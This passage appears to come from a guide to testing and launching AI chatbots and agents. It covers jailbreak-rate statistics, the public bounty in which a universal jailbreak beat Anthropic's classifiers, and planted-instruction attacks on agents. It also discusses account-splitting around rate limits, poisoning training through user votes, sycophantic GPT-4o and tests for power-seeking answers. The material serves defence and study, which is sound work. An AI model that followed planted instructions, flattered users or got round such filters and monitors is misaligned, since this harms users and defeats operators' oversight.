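The team first has to decide when a method counts as widely copied. It might choose the day the 50th unrelated account tries the method on the team's own system. The lag is the number of days from the earliest known post to that day.

Suppose the log contains ten earlier methods with lags of 2, 3, 5, 8, 14, 20, 26, 31, 45 and 76 days. If the team usually takes six days to notice a method and ten to test and fix it, five of the ten would have spread before the fix was ready, even though the average lag of 23 days is a week longer than the team needs. To stay ahead of nine of the ten, the team would have to do everything in less than three days. It could gain the most by noticing methods sooner and by preparing a temporary restriction to switch on while it works on the fix.

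The team should keep methods that have not spread in the log and record how many days each has been under observation. Leaving them out would make new methods look more urgent than they are. The team should shorten its estimate when votes are rising, new variants are appearing or the method needs no skill, and lengthen it when members are keeping the method to themselves. Once someone has used the method successfully in a public post on the operator's platform, the team should assume others have begun copying it.

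## Designing a test before launch that fits the platform

Retesting the methods that communities already share will not find undiscovered weaknesses. To look for those before launch, a company usually asks testers to attack the AI individually, in private sessions, for a few days or weeks, while the model and its instructions stay the same. Such a test can find many faults cheaply, but conditions after launch differ in at least six ways.

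| What the usual test leaves out | What can happen after launch | Where this matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | Users make so many attempts that a rare failure becomes almost certain | Public bots and APIs |
| Copying | Thousands of people repeat one person's success | Public bots |
| Shared context | Other people's messages change the answer | Public threads and group chats |
| Many accounts | One actor spreads requests out so that each account looks harmless | APIs |
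| Real rewards | Attackers persist because they want money, fame or a particular file | Everywhere, though the reward differs |
| Later changes | A new instruction or feature creates a weakness that did not exist during the test | Everywhere |

Microsoft stress-tested Tay before releasing it, but took the bot offline after about 16 hours. Few companies can afford to reproduce all six conditions, so an assessor should start with the ones that matter most on the platform being tested.

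### What a clean result can prove

Suppose one attack in 100,000 succeeds. The chance that 10,000 independent tests include at least one success is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)^10,000 ≈ 0.095

or about 9.5%. Nine times out of ten, the testers would see nothing wrong. If users then make a million attempts after launch, we would expect about ten successes, and the chance of having none at all is roughly 1 in 22,000.

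The testers don't know the true rate, of course. They know only that all 10,000 attempts failed. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible, we can ask which rate p would produce such a clean result 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^10,000 = 0.05

This gives a p of about 0.0003, or 3 in 10,000, which is the 95% upper bound. At that rate, a million attempts would produce about 300 successes. Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three, which puts the upper bound at about 3/n after n tests without a failure. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 therefore takes about 300,000 tests without a failure.

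Software can generate that many attempts, but the calculation holds only if the attempts are independent. Suppose a team takes 50 attack methods and has a program reword each one 200 times. If the versions of each method tend to succeed or fail together, the team has run closer to 50 tests than 10,000, and the upper bound rises from 0.03% to about 6%. A test report should give the number of distinct methods as well as the number of attempts.

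### When users copy a success

Independence is an even worse assumption after launch. The ten successes in the calculation above are unrelated, but on a public platform the first may be visible to people who can repeat it.

Let r be the average number of further successes that each success causes. If 10,000 people see an answer, one in 1,000 of them tries to copy it and half of those succeed, r is 5. At the same rates, r is 0.022 for an answer with 44 viewers, the median for Grok's replies.

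If r is below 1, ten original successes lead to about 10/(1 − r) in total, which is 20 if r is 0.5 and 100 if r is 0.9. If r is above 1, the total keeps growing until the operator fixes the weakness or people lose interest. With an r of 5, one success becomes 156 after three rounds of copying. The wave of sexualised Grok images in January 2026 probably grew partly this way.

A company can estimate part of r before launch. When a tester finds a method that works, the team can show the resulting exchange, as the platform would display it, to 20 people who have never seen it. If 12 of them can reproduce the result within ten minutes, the weakness needs fixing before launch, even if it took weeks to find. If nobody can, a public success would spread more slowly, though the discoverer could still publish instructions. The volunteers should work on a private copy and aim for a harmless output that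 the bot's rules forbid.

### Forecasting rare failures from a small test

A small test provides more information than a count of passes and failures. A model's answers vary, so an attack that fails once may succeed if someone sends it a thousand times. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use this variation in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* to estimate risks too rare to appear in the test. They define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that one answer to it shows the forbidden behaviour.

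1. The team collects, say, 1,000 queries like those it expects after launch and measures the elicitation probability of each. It can do this by sampling many answers, or by calculating the probability of a particular harmful answer from the probabilities the model assigns to words.

2. It converts each probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which spreads out very small probabilities so that a trend is easier to see.

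3. It fits a straight line to the ten highest scores. Jones and colleagues found that the score of the worst query expected among n queries rises roughly in proportion to log n, so ψ(n) = α + β log n, where the fit supplies α and β.

4. It extends the line to the number of queries expected after launch and converts the score back into a probability.

The choice of a straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with unusually large values.

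Suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴), and the worst in 1,000 has one of 1 in 1,000 (10⁻³). The exponent has shrunk in size from 4 to 3, a factor of three-quarters. The straight line implies that it will shrink by the same factor with each further tenfold increase in queries, first to 2.25 and then to about 1.69. The worst query in 100,000 would therefore succeed about 2% of the time. Anyone who found that query and sent it 50 times would have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once, even though no query in the test had worked more than about once in a thousand tries.

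Many weak queries can also add up. If 100,000 users each send a different query with a 1 in 100,000 chance of working, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%.

#### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested their method on requests for instructions to make ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. An AI model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. When the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the worst result among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of test sizes, 72% were. If the forecast is 1%, the true value could therefore be 0.1% or 10%. Forecasts this accurate are good enough for deciding whether to delay a launch, but not for promising a failure rate.

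The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they give the company false confidence.

Most of the experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, although a model can give the same dangerous advice in many ways. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, the researchers counted any answer that contained a key word. They predicted when the worst query would succeed in more than half of attempts, and were right 75% of the time.

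They also tried the method on 100,000 system prompts that gave a model different jobs and personalities. On multiple-choice questions, they forecast how likely the worst prompt was to make the model choose a misaligned answer, such as one that increased its own power. Their forecasts were off by an average of 5 percentage points. A company that sells API access could use a similar test, because it can't examine every system prompt its customers will write.

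#### What the forecasts assume

The method assumes that the test queries resemble the ones users will send and that attackers do not adapt. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that real adversaries may change their queries in response to the model. On a public platform, the mix of queries can change within an hour once thousands of people start sending a query that worked. The experiments also covered deployments at most a thousand times larger than the test. A team that has 1,000 test queries and expects a billion requests would be extrapolating to a deployment a million times larger than its test.

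A team can reduce the mismatch by taking its queries from a small trial release and making separate forecasts for different conditions, since a forecast from empty chats doesn't apply to hostile threads. No forecast can cover a feature that the company hasn't built yet.

### Private tests, public tests and prizes

In early 2025 Anthropic published the results of a private and a public test of its constitutional classifiers, filters that check the requests sent to a model and the answers it gives, and block those that look dangerous. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the private test, which Anthropic ran through HackerOne, a company that organises rewards for finding security flaws. Anthropic accepted 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 took an active part over two months. They tried to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers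 to all ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but nobody succeeded.

Anthropic's announcement *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which has the same title as the paper, describes the public test. From 3 to 10 February 2025, anyone could try to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic added cash prizes on 5 February. Nobody got past all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh days. One of the four, a team of two, had found a universal jailbreak.

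A third test had more participants. In March and April 2025, the company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, held a competition to attack AI agents that had access to simulated tools. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports the results for 22 models in 44 scenarios. In one scenario, participants tried to make an AI medical assistant disclose another patient's records.

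| | Anthropic's private test | Anthropic's public test | Agent competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 183 active | 339 | Almost 2,000 |
| Length | Two months | One week | 30 days |
| Effort | About 4,720 hours, with a plausible range of 3,242 to 7,417 | More than 300,000 chat interactions, about 3,700 hours | About 1.8 million attempts |
| Successes | None of 113 reports answered all ten questions | Four participants passed all eight questions, one with a universal jailbreak | More than 62,000 |
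| Money | $95,000 paid | $55,000 paid | $171,800 prize pool |

#### Did the public test work better?

Public participants found in a week what selected testers had missed in two months, but the results are not directly comparable. The two tests used different questions. Public participants could check their answers instantly with an automated grader, whereas most of the private testers got one retry per submission. The public also probably faced a less strict system, because the original classifiers refused about 44% of ordinary traffic and Anthropic changed them after the private test to refuse fewer harmless requests.

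If the public test had lasted five days, Anthropic could have reported that 339 people had failed to break the system. Attackers after launch have no deadline, so a test report should include when the successes came and whether people were still making progress when the test ended.

Anthropic points out that the public test was easier than a real attack in two respects. Someone who wanted to make a chemical weapon would have no grader and could check an answer only by following its instructions. The company also left the classifiers unchanged all week, while it could normally investigate suspicious users and fix weaknesses.

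#### Does a partial success count?

The programmer Simon Willison was disappointed that the private test rewarded only universal jailbreaks, because a method that worked on some of the questions would still have exposed a worrying gap. The results partly support him. Nine of the 113 reports contained answers to more than six questions with at least half the detail that an unprotected model gave. When Sharma and colleagues required the full level of detail, no report contained answers to more than five.

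The researchers chose their goal because an inexperienced person making a weapon needs correct help with nearly every step. In their simplified model, such a person has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer for each step, so the chance of getting one for all of ten steps is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. That reasoning suits weapons, but each test should define success according to the harm it is meant to prevent. A public bot fails if it posts one racist reply, as does an enterprise tool that reveals one password.

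#### Faults outside the model

In the private test, a programming error let through up to 128 tokens of an answer after the filter had flagged it as harmful. The report that revealed the error at first looked like a universal jailbreak. Someone testing only the filter would not have found the error.

Many of the best-scoring testers exploited the grading instead of defeating the filters. Some reworded dangerous questions until they were almost harmless, and others produced very long answers that happened to contain enough of the expected phrases. In the public test, the automated grader refused to grade about 1% of all submissions and about 10% of those for the fourth question. Anthropic estimates that regrading would have changed the result for 0.26% of all submissions. Because grading errors can make a system look weaker or stronger than it is, people should check a sample of both the submissions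 that passed and those that didn't.

#### What the agent competition adds

In the agent competition, dividing successes by attempts gives a rate of about 3.4%, but the published rate is 12.7% because it counts sessions, and one session can contain many attempts. Comparing two products' attack success rates therefore requires first checking what each is a percentage of.

Instructions planted in material that the agent read worked in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for requests typed directly into the chat. For forbidden actions, such as misusing a tool, the rates were 36.8% and 4.2%. A company that tests its agent only through chat is likely to miss the type of attack that works more often.

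A product launched today faces attackers with years of practice, and the competition suggests that practice helps them. Its organisers warn that the success rate of attacks on OpenAI's o3 may be inflated because they introduced the model late, after participants had practised on other models for weeks.

After the competition, the researchers selected 4,700 effective attacks and tried them on 19 models. Most of the models, including two that hadn't been in the competition, broke nearly all of the rules tested within 10 to 100 attempts. These attacks had already worked at least once, so the result does not show how often a new attempt succeeds. Attacks that beat the more resistant models were especially likely to work on others, so a team with a small budget should try those first.

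#### What prizes and leaderboards reproduce

Prizes give people a reason to keep trying, and a leaderboard offers the recognition that many jailbreakers say they want. Both attract people who think differently from a company's own staff. But prize money is often small compared with what a criminal could earn. The agent competition's prize pool works out at less than $3 per successful attack.

Competitions are bad at reproducing how users copy each other's attacks, because a contestant with a working method has good reason to hide it from rivals, while a prankster on a social network wants everyone to see it. Contestants also don't risk their jobs by attacking, and few have a grudge against the company. Sharma and colleagues selected their testers partly for ethical judgement, which is sensible when the subject is weapons but leaves out the people the company is most worried about.

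The scoring also affects what people look for. If a leaderboard counts successes, participants gain by finding one weakness and exploiting it many times. If only the first success earns money, people may stop looking once someone has won. The agent competition combined rewards for quantity, speed and being the first to break a model. An organiser could add a second round in which everyone receives the winning methods from the first and tries to extend them. This would more closely resemble a community that shares its methods.

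More recent tests have combined paid testers with specialist organisations. Cunningham, Persic and colleagues (2026) again worked with HackerOne to test an improved version of the classifiers, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. The UK AI Security Institute, its US counterpart CAISI and the research organisation FAR.AI also attacked various versions of the system.

### A test plan for each setting

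All four plans below compare an attack with ordinary use of the same product, because a failure that also occurs without an attack needs a different fix. The numbers are illustrative.

#### Hostile threads for a public bot

The team writes 100 neutral questions and puts each one in five places: a new thread, a friendly thread, a hostile thread, a thread in which ten accounts repeat the same false claim, and a thread that already contains an offensive reply from the bot. Repeating each combination ten times produces 5,000 conversations. Raters should see the replies without the thread above, so that a hostile discussion doesn't influence their ratings.

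Some threads should continue for 20 replies, because each reply may look acceptable on its own while the conversation slowly gets worse. If the bot searches public posts, the team should also place false posts where a private copy of the bot will find them, and vary how many accounts appear to support each one.

A feature that alters people's photographs needs its own test, in which testers try to reach a forbidden result through several small edits. Judges should compare the final picture with the original.

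#### Disputed authority in a group chat

The team varies who makes a request, where they make it and what they want. The requester is the assistant's owner, an ordinary member, a former member or someone using the owner's name. The team tests requests in both the existing chat and a new one because an agent in *Agents of Chaos* recognised an impostor in one channel but obeyed him in another. Each request is to read a private fact, change a setting or delete a file. Running each of the 24 combinations 50 times gives 1,200 conversations.

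The disputes should include some that are hard to settle. Two members might each say that the owner put them in charge, or, while the owner is away, five might insist that the owner has changed a rule. The team must decide in advance what the assistant should do in each case. If the team can't agree, the model is unlikely to handle the case reliably.

#### Planted documents for an enterprise tool

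The team creates a fictional employee with a mailbox, a calendar and files. Some of the files contain unique, meaningless strings that stand in for secrets, so any leak is easy to trace. One tester hides instructions in an invoice, a CV, a calendar invitation and a shared document. A second tester, who doesn't know where the instructions are, spends a day using the tool for ordinary work. The team then repeats the day with copies of the same documents without the hidden instructions.

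Half of the planted instructions should look like normal business requests, such as asking for a copy of a report. The team should search everything the tool sends out for the secret strings, because the tool may leak data even when the employee sees a good answer. Trials are most valuable when the employee has access to both outside mail and confidential files.

#### Linked and unlinked accounts for an API

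The team tries to collect 50,000 harmless answers on one narrow subject, first with a single account, then with 20 accounts that share a payment card and a network address, and finally with 20 accounts that have different cards, addresses and schedules. Each time, it records how many answers it collects before the provider steps in.

Suppose the provider stops the single account after 2,000 answers and the linked accounts after 5,000, but the unlinked accounts collect all 50,000. This would show that the provider can catch careless attackers, and roughly how many answers a careful one could collect. The team should also include 20 accounts that behave like honest customers in one office. If the provider blocks those too, its rules are probably too broad.

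### Deciding what counts as a pass

The company should write down its pass criteria before the test, when nobody has an interest in explaining away a bad result. It can start from the amount of harm it could accept after launch. Suppose it expects 200,000 hostile attempts on a public bot in the first month and decides that it could cope with 20 insulting replies. The failure rate then has to be below 1 in 10,000, and showing that takes about 30,000 tests without a failure. If one test fails, the company needs about 47,000 tests in total.

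Copying makes the standard much stricter. If r is 0.9, each original success turns into ten, so only two of the 20 insulting replies can be original. The acceptable failure rate falls to 1 in 100,000, and the number of clean tests needed rises to 300,000. It may be easier to reduce r, for example by hiding each reply until the bot's filters have checked it twice.

Some harms are so serious that even one case is unacceptable. No realistic test could show that an image tool will never sexualise a photograph of a child. The company should remove the ability, or put an independent check between the model and publication and test that check separately.

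| Setting | Example of a pass criterion for security | Example of a criterion for usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Public bot | No rule-breaking reply in 3,000 conversations under hostile threads | It answers at least 95% of neutral questions in the same threads |
| Group chat | Nobody but the verified owner gets a restricted action in 1,200 conversations | The owner succeeds in at least 95% of legitimate requests |
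| Enterprise tool | No secret string leaves the test system in 3,000 trials | Employees finish as many tasks as they do with clean documents |
| API | Unlinked accounts collect fewer than 10,000 answers before a review | No honest test customer loses access for more than an hour |

The usefulness criteria stop a company from cheating on the test with a bot that refuses everything. The classifiers in Anthropic's private test were far too strict to sell, and a company in a hurry might relax such a system just before launch without retesting it.

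A company can also cheat without meaning to by repeating a test until the product passes. A system with a true failure rate of 3 in 10,000 has only a 5% chance of getting through 10,000 tests without a failure. If the company repeats the whole process up to ten times, with a trivial change between runs, the chance of at least one clean result is about 40%. The report should list every test, including abandoned ones.

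Averages cause a similar problem. If 9,900 tests run in empty chats with no failures, and 100 run under hostile threads with five failures, the overall failure rate is only 0.05%. But the rate under hostile threads, where the attackers will be, is 5%.

A pass should also expire when the system changes. The company should briefly repeat the most important tests after changing the system prompt, updating the model or adding a data source. It should redo the full test when a change affects who can see the answers, what the AI can do to other people or whose text it reads. X's photo-editing feature would have required a full retest because, at a minimum, it changed what the AI could do to other people.

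### What the law requires before a major new feature

European and British law already require some companies to assess such changes. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) puts its strictest duties on services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires these services to assess the serious risks they pose to society at least once a year, and also before they release a function likely to have a critical impact on those risks. Article 35 requires them to respond with reasonable, proportionate and effective measures.

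The UK's Online Safety Act covers many smaller services too. A company must assess the risk that people will encounter illegal content on its service or use the service to commit certain crimes. Before making a significant change to the service's design or operation, it must assess the effect. Services that children are likely to use have a similar duty for content that harms children. The maximum fine is 10% of worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026).

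Neither law specifies how many attacks a test must include or what score counts as a pass, so a company has to justify its own choices. Dated test plans and results would help it do so. Both duties mainly concern services open to the public, so a company's internal assistant will normally fall outside them.

The EU's strictest duties now extend beyond social networks. In August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large service, along with Reddit and Roblox, according to Law360's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox ID'd For Extra EU Digital Safeguards*.

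Regulators have begun to act on poor risk assessments as well as harmful content. In November 2026 the Commission reached the preliminary view that TikTok had not properly assessed how its recommendations can lead people into long runs of harmful videos (Isola, *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, 2026). In October the UK regulator, Ofcom, announced that it was investigating whether Meta had failed to meet its duties to assess the risk of illegal content (*Investigation into Meta’s compliance with illegal content risk assessment duties*, 2026).

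#### Where the Grok investigations stand

X has published three annual risk reports under the DSA, and none mentions Grok as a risk, according to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026). Vergnolle argues that X should have included Grok because it is either part of X's service or a closely related system. If a company can decide which of its integrated products to assess, it can leave out the riskiest. One of the reports also classed the spread of child sexual abuse material on X as a "low risk item".

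X may have had little capacity to test Grok thoroughly. Vergnolle cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. By the end of that year, Grok had 83.5 million monthly users, according to an outside estimate.

The Commission's investigation was still open on 3 December 2026. It is separate from the case over misleading blue checkmarks and other matters, in which the Commission fined X €120 million in late 2025. Cook and Chan (2026) report in *EU vows to defend its stand against X* that X is challenging that fine in court with the US Justice Department's support.

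In Britain, Ofcom opened its investigation of X in January 2026. By mid-October it had begun deciding whether the company had met its legal duties, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). Ofcom had found that some users who hadn't verified their age could still see pornography on X. After X changed its systems, Ofcom narrowed the investigation to how X handles illegal content and complaints. The News International, citing Reuters, also reports that Grok had still been generating sexualised images of people even when users said the subjects had not consented.

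An EU ban on AI tools that undress people in pictures took effect the same week Vergnolle's article came out. Vergnolle questions whether Europe needs new rules more than it needs to enforce the old ones. The case for enforcement is strong here, because the DSA already required X to assess such a feature before release if it was likely to have a critical impact. But enforcement after the fact is slow, and the Commission had not finished its investigation eleven months after the wave of images.

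## Launching in stages and responding to a group attack

A staged launch gives a product to a limited number of real users first and admits more as the operator learns how they use it. This can reveal faults that testers miss, because users have their own goals and can keep using the product for as long as they like.

Microsoft launched a chat version of its Bing search engine in stages in February 2023, starting with people on a waiting list. Its experts had already attacked the product in many rounds of testing, according to Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023). Within a week, the preview also revealed that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into a tone that Microsoft did not intend. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week* gives two likely causes: a very long session could confuse the model about which question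 it was answering, and the model sometimes copied the tone of the questions. Grok had a similar fault in July 2025, when its instructions were to match the tone of a thread.

Microsoft added that most users wouldn't run into the problem, because it took a lot of prompting. Attackers, however, are willing to do a lot of prompting.

A small trial can also give false reassurance. Before releasing the flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025, OpenAI ran an A/B test, which gives some users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's. The users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway and later called that the wrong decision. People often enjoy flattery, so measuring satisfaction was unlikely to reveal the fault. It would be just as unlikely to reveal a successful jailbreak, because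 the user is pleased to get the forbidden answer.

Some launches are staged for a different reason, to give defenders a head start. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos Preview, a model skilled at finding security flaws, only to selected technology and cybersecurity companies, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models this choice as a game. A public release gives attackers and defenders the new model at the same time, while an early release to defenders leaves attackers one generation behind, so defenders can start patching first. The early group has to be trustworthy, so it is a poor sample of the people who will attack the product later.

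A developer that plans to let anyone download its model has even more reason to launch in stages, because it can't recall the copies. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) recommends steps such as a beta test before the release, while the developer can still change the model's safeguards.

### Why a trusted group can mislead

Attackers may wait for a larger audience. Suppose a prankster finds a working method during a preview, when 1,000 people would see the result. If each viewer is worth 0.01, as in the payoff model, using the method now is worth 10. After the public launch, the same post might reach 100,000 people and be worth 1,000. If using the method now would lead the operator to fix the weakness, waiting has the higher expected value whenever the method has more than a 1% chance of still working at launch.

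A reward for private reports could change that decision, but it would have to be large. A prankster who thinks the method has a 30% chance of surviving expects to gain 300 by waiting.

Invited users also differ from the public in ways that make a preview look safe. The operator knows who they are, they want to keep their access, and there are too few of them to copy one another on a large scale. Before Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public in June 2026, outside testers spent over 1,000 hours on it without finding a universal jailbreak (Claims Journal, 2026). In 2025, members of the public found one in a week after selected testers had failed for two months, although the two tests differed in other ways.

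### Choosing the stages

The operator has to decide who gets access, whether other people can see the answers, how much each account may do, and what will trigger a pause. It is best to change one of the first three at a time, so that the cause of a new problem is easier to find. A public bot might go through these stages, with invented numbers:

| Stage | Who gets access | Who sees the answers | Daily requests per account |
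|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 invited people | Only the person asking | 20 |
| 2 | 5,000 accounts chosen at random | Only the person asking | 20 |
| 3 | The same 5,000 accounts | Everyone | 20 |
| 4 | Everyone | Everyone | 20 |
| 5 | Everyone | Everyone | 100 |

The second stage brings in unvetted people. Attackers first have an audience in the third stage, so it should last long enough for them to notice. Even then, some will hold back until the fourth stage, and the operator should have its largest response team on duty that week.

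### How quickly a fault can spread

Suppose, for illustration, that the number of people copying a successful attack doubles every two hours, so that it grows by a factor of 2^(t/2) after t hours. A fix after four hours would stop the growth at 4 times the starting number. By 16 hours, roughly how long both Tay and Grok's faulty update stayed live, the number would have grown to 256 times the starting number.

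Real growth slows down because posts drop out of people's feeds, the joke gets old, users go to bed, and eventually most people who would want to try it have. In the wave of Grok images in January 2026, the total over nine days was about 14 times the total over the previous nine, which is fewer than four doublings, though the daily peak may have been higher.

The table starts with ten people and compares unlimited doubling with growth that levels off because only 1,000 people are interested.

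| Time until the fix | Unlimited doubling | Only 1,000 people interested |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 40 | 39 |
| 8 hours | 160 | 139 |
| 16 hours | 2,560 | 721 |

The ceiling makes a large difference after 16 hours but almost none after four, so even an operator who doubts that an attack could grow 256-fold has good reason to act early.

The same arithmetic helps set the trigger for a pause. Suppose the operator can tolerate 20 insulting replies and needs six hours to respond. If the number of replies doubles every two hours, it grows eightfold in that time, so the operator has to start responding by the second reply. An operator that could respond in two hours could wait until the tenth.

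Response time includes noticing the problem, deciding what to do and putting the fix in place. OpenAI finished releasing the GPT-4o update on a Friday and spent two days watching how people used it. The problem was clear by Sunday, and late that night the company changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In a group attack, it also makes sense to apply a quick, partial fix while preparing the full one.

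### Bing Chat's conversation limits

Bing had trouble in sessions of 15 or more questions. Instead of waiting for a better model, Microsoft limited users to five turns per session, well below that length, and 50 turns per day. A turn is one question and its reply. After five turns, the user had to start a new topic with an empty context.

Microsoft justified the five-turn limit in *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat* by saying that the vast majority of users found their answers within five turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. The 1% figure doesn't show how many conversations the limit affected, because five turns make ten messages, so the limit also cut short every conversation of 11 to 49 messages.

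Many users asked for longer chats. Microsoft first raised the limits to six turns per session and 60 per day, according to Microsoft's *The new Bing and Edge increasing limits on chat sessions*. Windows Central's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30* reports that the limits later rose to 30 and 300. Thirty turns is well above the length at which the trouble first appeared, so Microsoft was presumably also relying on other improvements by then.

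A limit like this does not stop an attack that works in one message. It also fails in a public thread, where 30 people can write one message each without any of them reaching a personal limit. In that case, the operator could limit how many earlier posts the bot reads.

### Repairing a weakness from a few examples

Developers can make some repairs quickly without changing the main model. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers stop relying on a perfect defence and prepare to block each new kind of jailbreak soon after it appears.

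1. The operator finds a jailbreak that has succeeded.

2. A language model writes many similar ones with different harmful requests. The researchers generated 1,000 for each type of attack.

3. The operator uses these, along with harmless requests, to train a filter that checks messages before they reach the main model.

The tests covered six types of attack and three models. After the filter had learned from one example of each type, the success rate fell by a factor of more than 240 for similar attacks and more than 15 for altered versions. If a method works 48% of the time and 10,000 people try it once each, this filter would reduce 4,800 successes to about 20, or to about 320 if people had altered the method. Filters that search for telltale patterns of text also did well against the original attacks, but lost more of their effect against altered ones. The trained filter only slightly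 increased refusals of harmless requests.

The results are encouraging, but the researchers chose the altered versions in advance. A real group would try its next version against the new filter and share whatever worked. The method also depends on somebody noticing the first successful attack.

Filters need updating even without a sudden attack. Piet and colleagues trained a detector on jailbreaks and ordinary requests from one month of 2023 and tested it on the following nine months. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. They then retrained it every week on new requests, using the detector's own outputs as labels so that nobody had to read the requests. With false alarms on 0.1% of harmless requests, the retrained detector missed 0.3% of jailbreaks over the whole period, compared with about 4% for the original. Having people label every request gave no better result.

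The method needs enough labelled data at the start. A detector that began with only one week of labelled data and was retrained monthly caught 95.6% of jailbreaks at a false alarm rate of 0.3%. Retraining barely helped, since the detector caught 95.5% without it.

Piet and colleagues also tested it on two kinds of computer-generated jailbreak that were absent from its training data, and it caught only 14% and 10% of those that worked. A second system, which uses the test with ten harmful requests described earlier, caught 79% and 51%. Its false alarm rate was higher, at about 1%, so its findings are better suited to human review than to automatic blocking.

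The researchers assumed that attackers would not adapt to the detector. If a group found a method the detector missed, weekly retraining would label those attacks harmless and might make them harder to catch. A week is also too long to wait when an attack is spreading within hours. A public bot therefore needs a quick repair for the attack in progress as well as regular retraining for gradual change.

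### Learning from users after launch

Letting a model learn from its users is appealing because they know what they wanted. Meta tried this with BlenderBot 3, a chatbot it opened to adults in the United States in August 2022. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) set out a plan for the chatbot to keep learning from conversations and feedback. Users had to agree not to provoke offensive statements on purpose. Within days, the bot was repeating antisemitic stereotypes and seemed unsure whether Joe Biden was president, according to *Meta asked users to test its A.I. chatbot* (Hearing, 2022).

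Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, later analysed 227,637 of the conversations. They classed a conversation as adversarial if a safety filter had flagged more than 5% of its messages. By this measure 26% were adversarial, so the agreement had not kept hostile users away.

Users did not flag the bot's inappropriate messages reliably. They flagged about 0.1% of its messages as inappropriate, while paid raters put the true share at 1.1%. Part of the gap arose because most users gave no feedback. The raters also considered 46% of the messages flagged as inappropriate to be good replies, so training directly on the flags would have taught the bot to avoid many good answers. Meta used the raters' judgements to help filter the data, and the resulting model, BlenderBot 3x, gave good responses 94.4% of the time, compared with 85.3%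 for the original.

#### Separating helpful users from trolls

In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) studied how to learn from helpful users while ignoring malicious ones. They trained a small model to tell safe messages from unsafe ones, using labels that came half from helpers and half from simulated trolls. To find the trolls, they split the data into parts, trained a model on all but one part, and compared its predictions with the users' labels in the remaining part. They could then discard individual messages whose labels didn't match the predictions, or everything from a user whose labels failed to match too often.

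The table gives the final model's error rate. "Ordinary trolls" gave the wrong label 80% of the time. "Disguised trolls" submitted only unsafe messages that were hard to recognise, and labelled them all safe.

| Method | Ordinary trolls | Disguised trolls |
|---|---|---|
| No filtering | 31% | 21% |
| Discard suspicious messages | 19% | 31% |
| Discard suspicious users | 23% | 38% |
| Discard both | 12% | 28% |
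| Remove all troll data perfectly | 8% | 5% |

Judging users as well as messages worked best against ordinary trolls, because people who mislabel one message tend to mislabel others. Against disguised trolls, all three filters made the model worse than using no filter. An organised group would have good reason to act like the disguised trolls. It could also spread its feedback over many accounts, leaving too little history to judge any of them.

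#### When a few votes affect everyone

In the experiments by Hillel and colleagues, described earlier, a few hundred malicious prompts and votes changed a small model's answers for all its users. The model's score on a general knowledge test hardly moved, so a company that checked only overall ability before releasing an update would have missed the change. The danger depends partly on how the company trains the model. Hillel and colleagues report an effect of 65% on multiple-choice questions with one common training method and 11% with another.

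The safest policy for a public bot is to use feedback to find problems and leave it out of the model's training. If a company does train on it, these precautions should help:

- Train in batches that people have sampled and checked, and keep the previous version ready to restore.

- Limit how many votes count from each account and on each narrow subject. The limit should be a number, not a percentage, because honest votes don't reliably dilute malicious ones.

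- Ignore votes on answers whose wording the user dictated.

- Before release, compare the old and new models on any subject that has suddenly attracted a lot of votes.

### Choosing a response

During an attack, the operator can also restrict what users may do. Each restriction changes a different part of the payoff model, so its effect depends on what the attackers want.

| Response | Whom it deters most | Whom it hardly affects | Cost to honest users |
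|---|---|---|---|
| Hide answers from the public | Pranksters and people copying them | Anyone who wants the output for private use | They can't read or correct answers given to others |
| Limit requests | One person making many attempts | A crowd making one attempt each | Heavy users run out |
| Require payment | Casual imitators, and operators who need thousands of accounts | Well-funded groups and users of stolen accounts | People who can't pay lose access |
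| Check identities | People with a job or reputation to protect | Campaigners who are proud of the attack | Loss of privacy, and exclusion of people without documents |
| Withdraw the feature | Everyone, while it is off | People who already have the output | Everyone loses the feature |

Rate limits are less effective against attacks spread across several accounts. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, cutting each account's daily allowance from 50 attempts to five reduces the chance of at least one success from 39.5% to 4.9% for someone with one account. Ten accounts together still allow 50 attempts a day, and so a 39.5% chance, whether they belong to one person or to ten friends.

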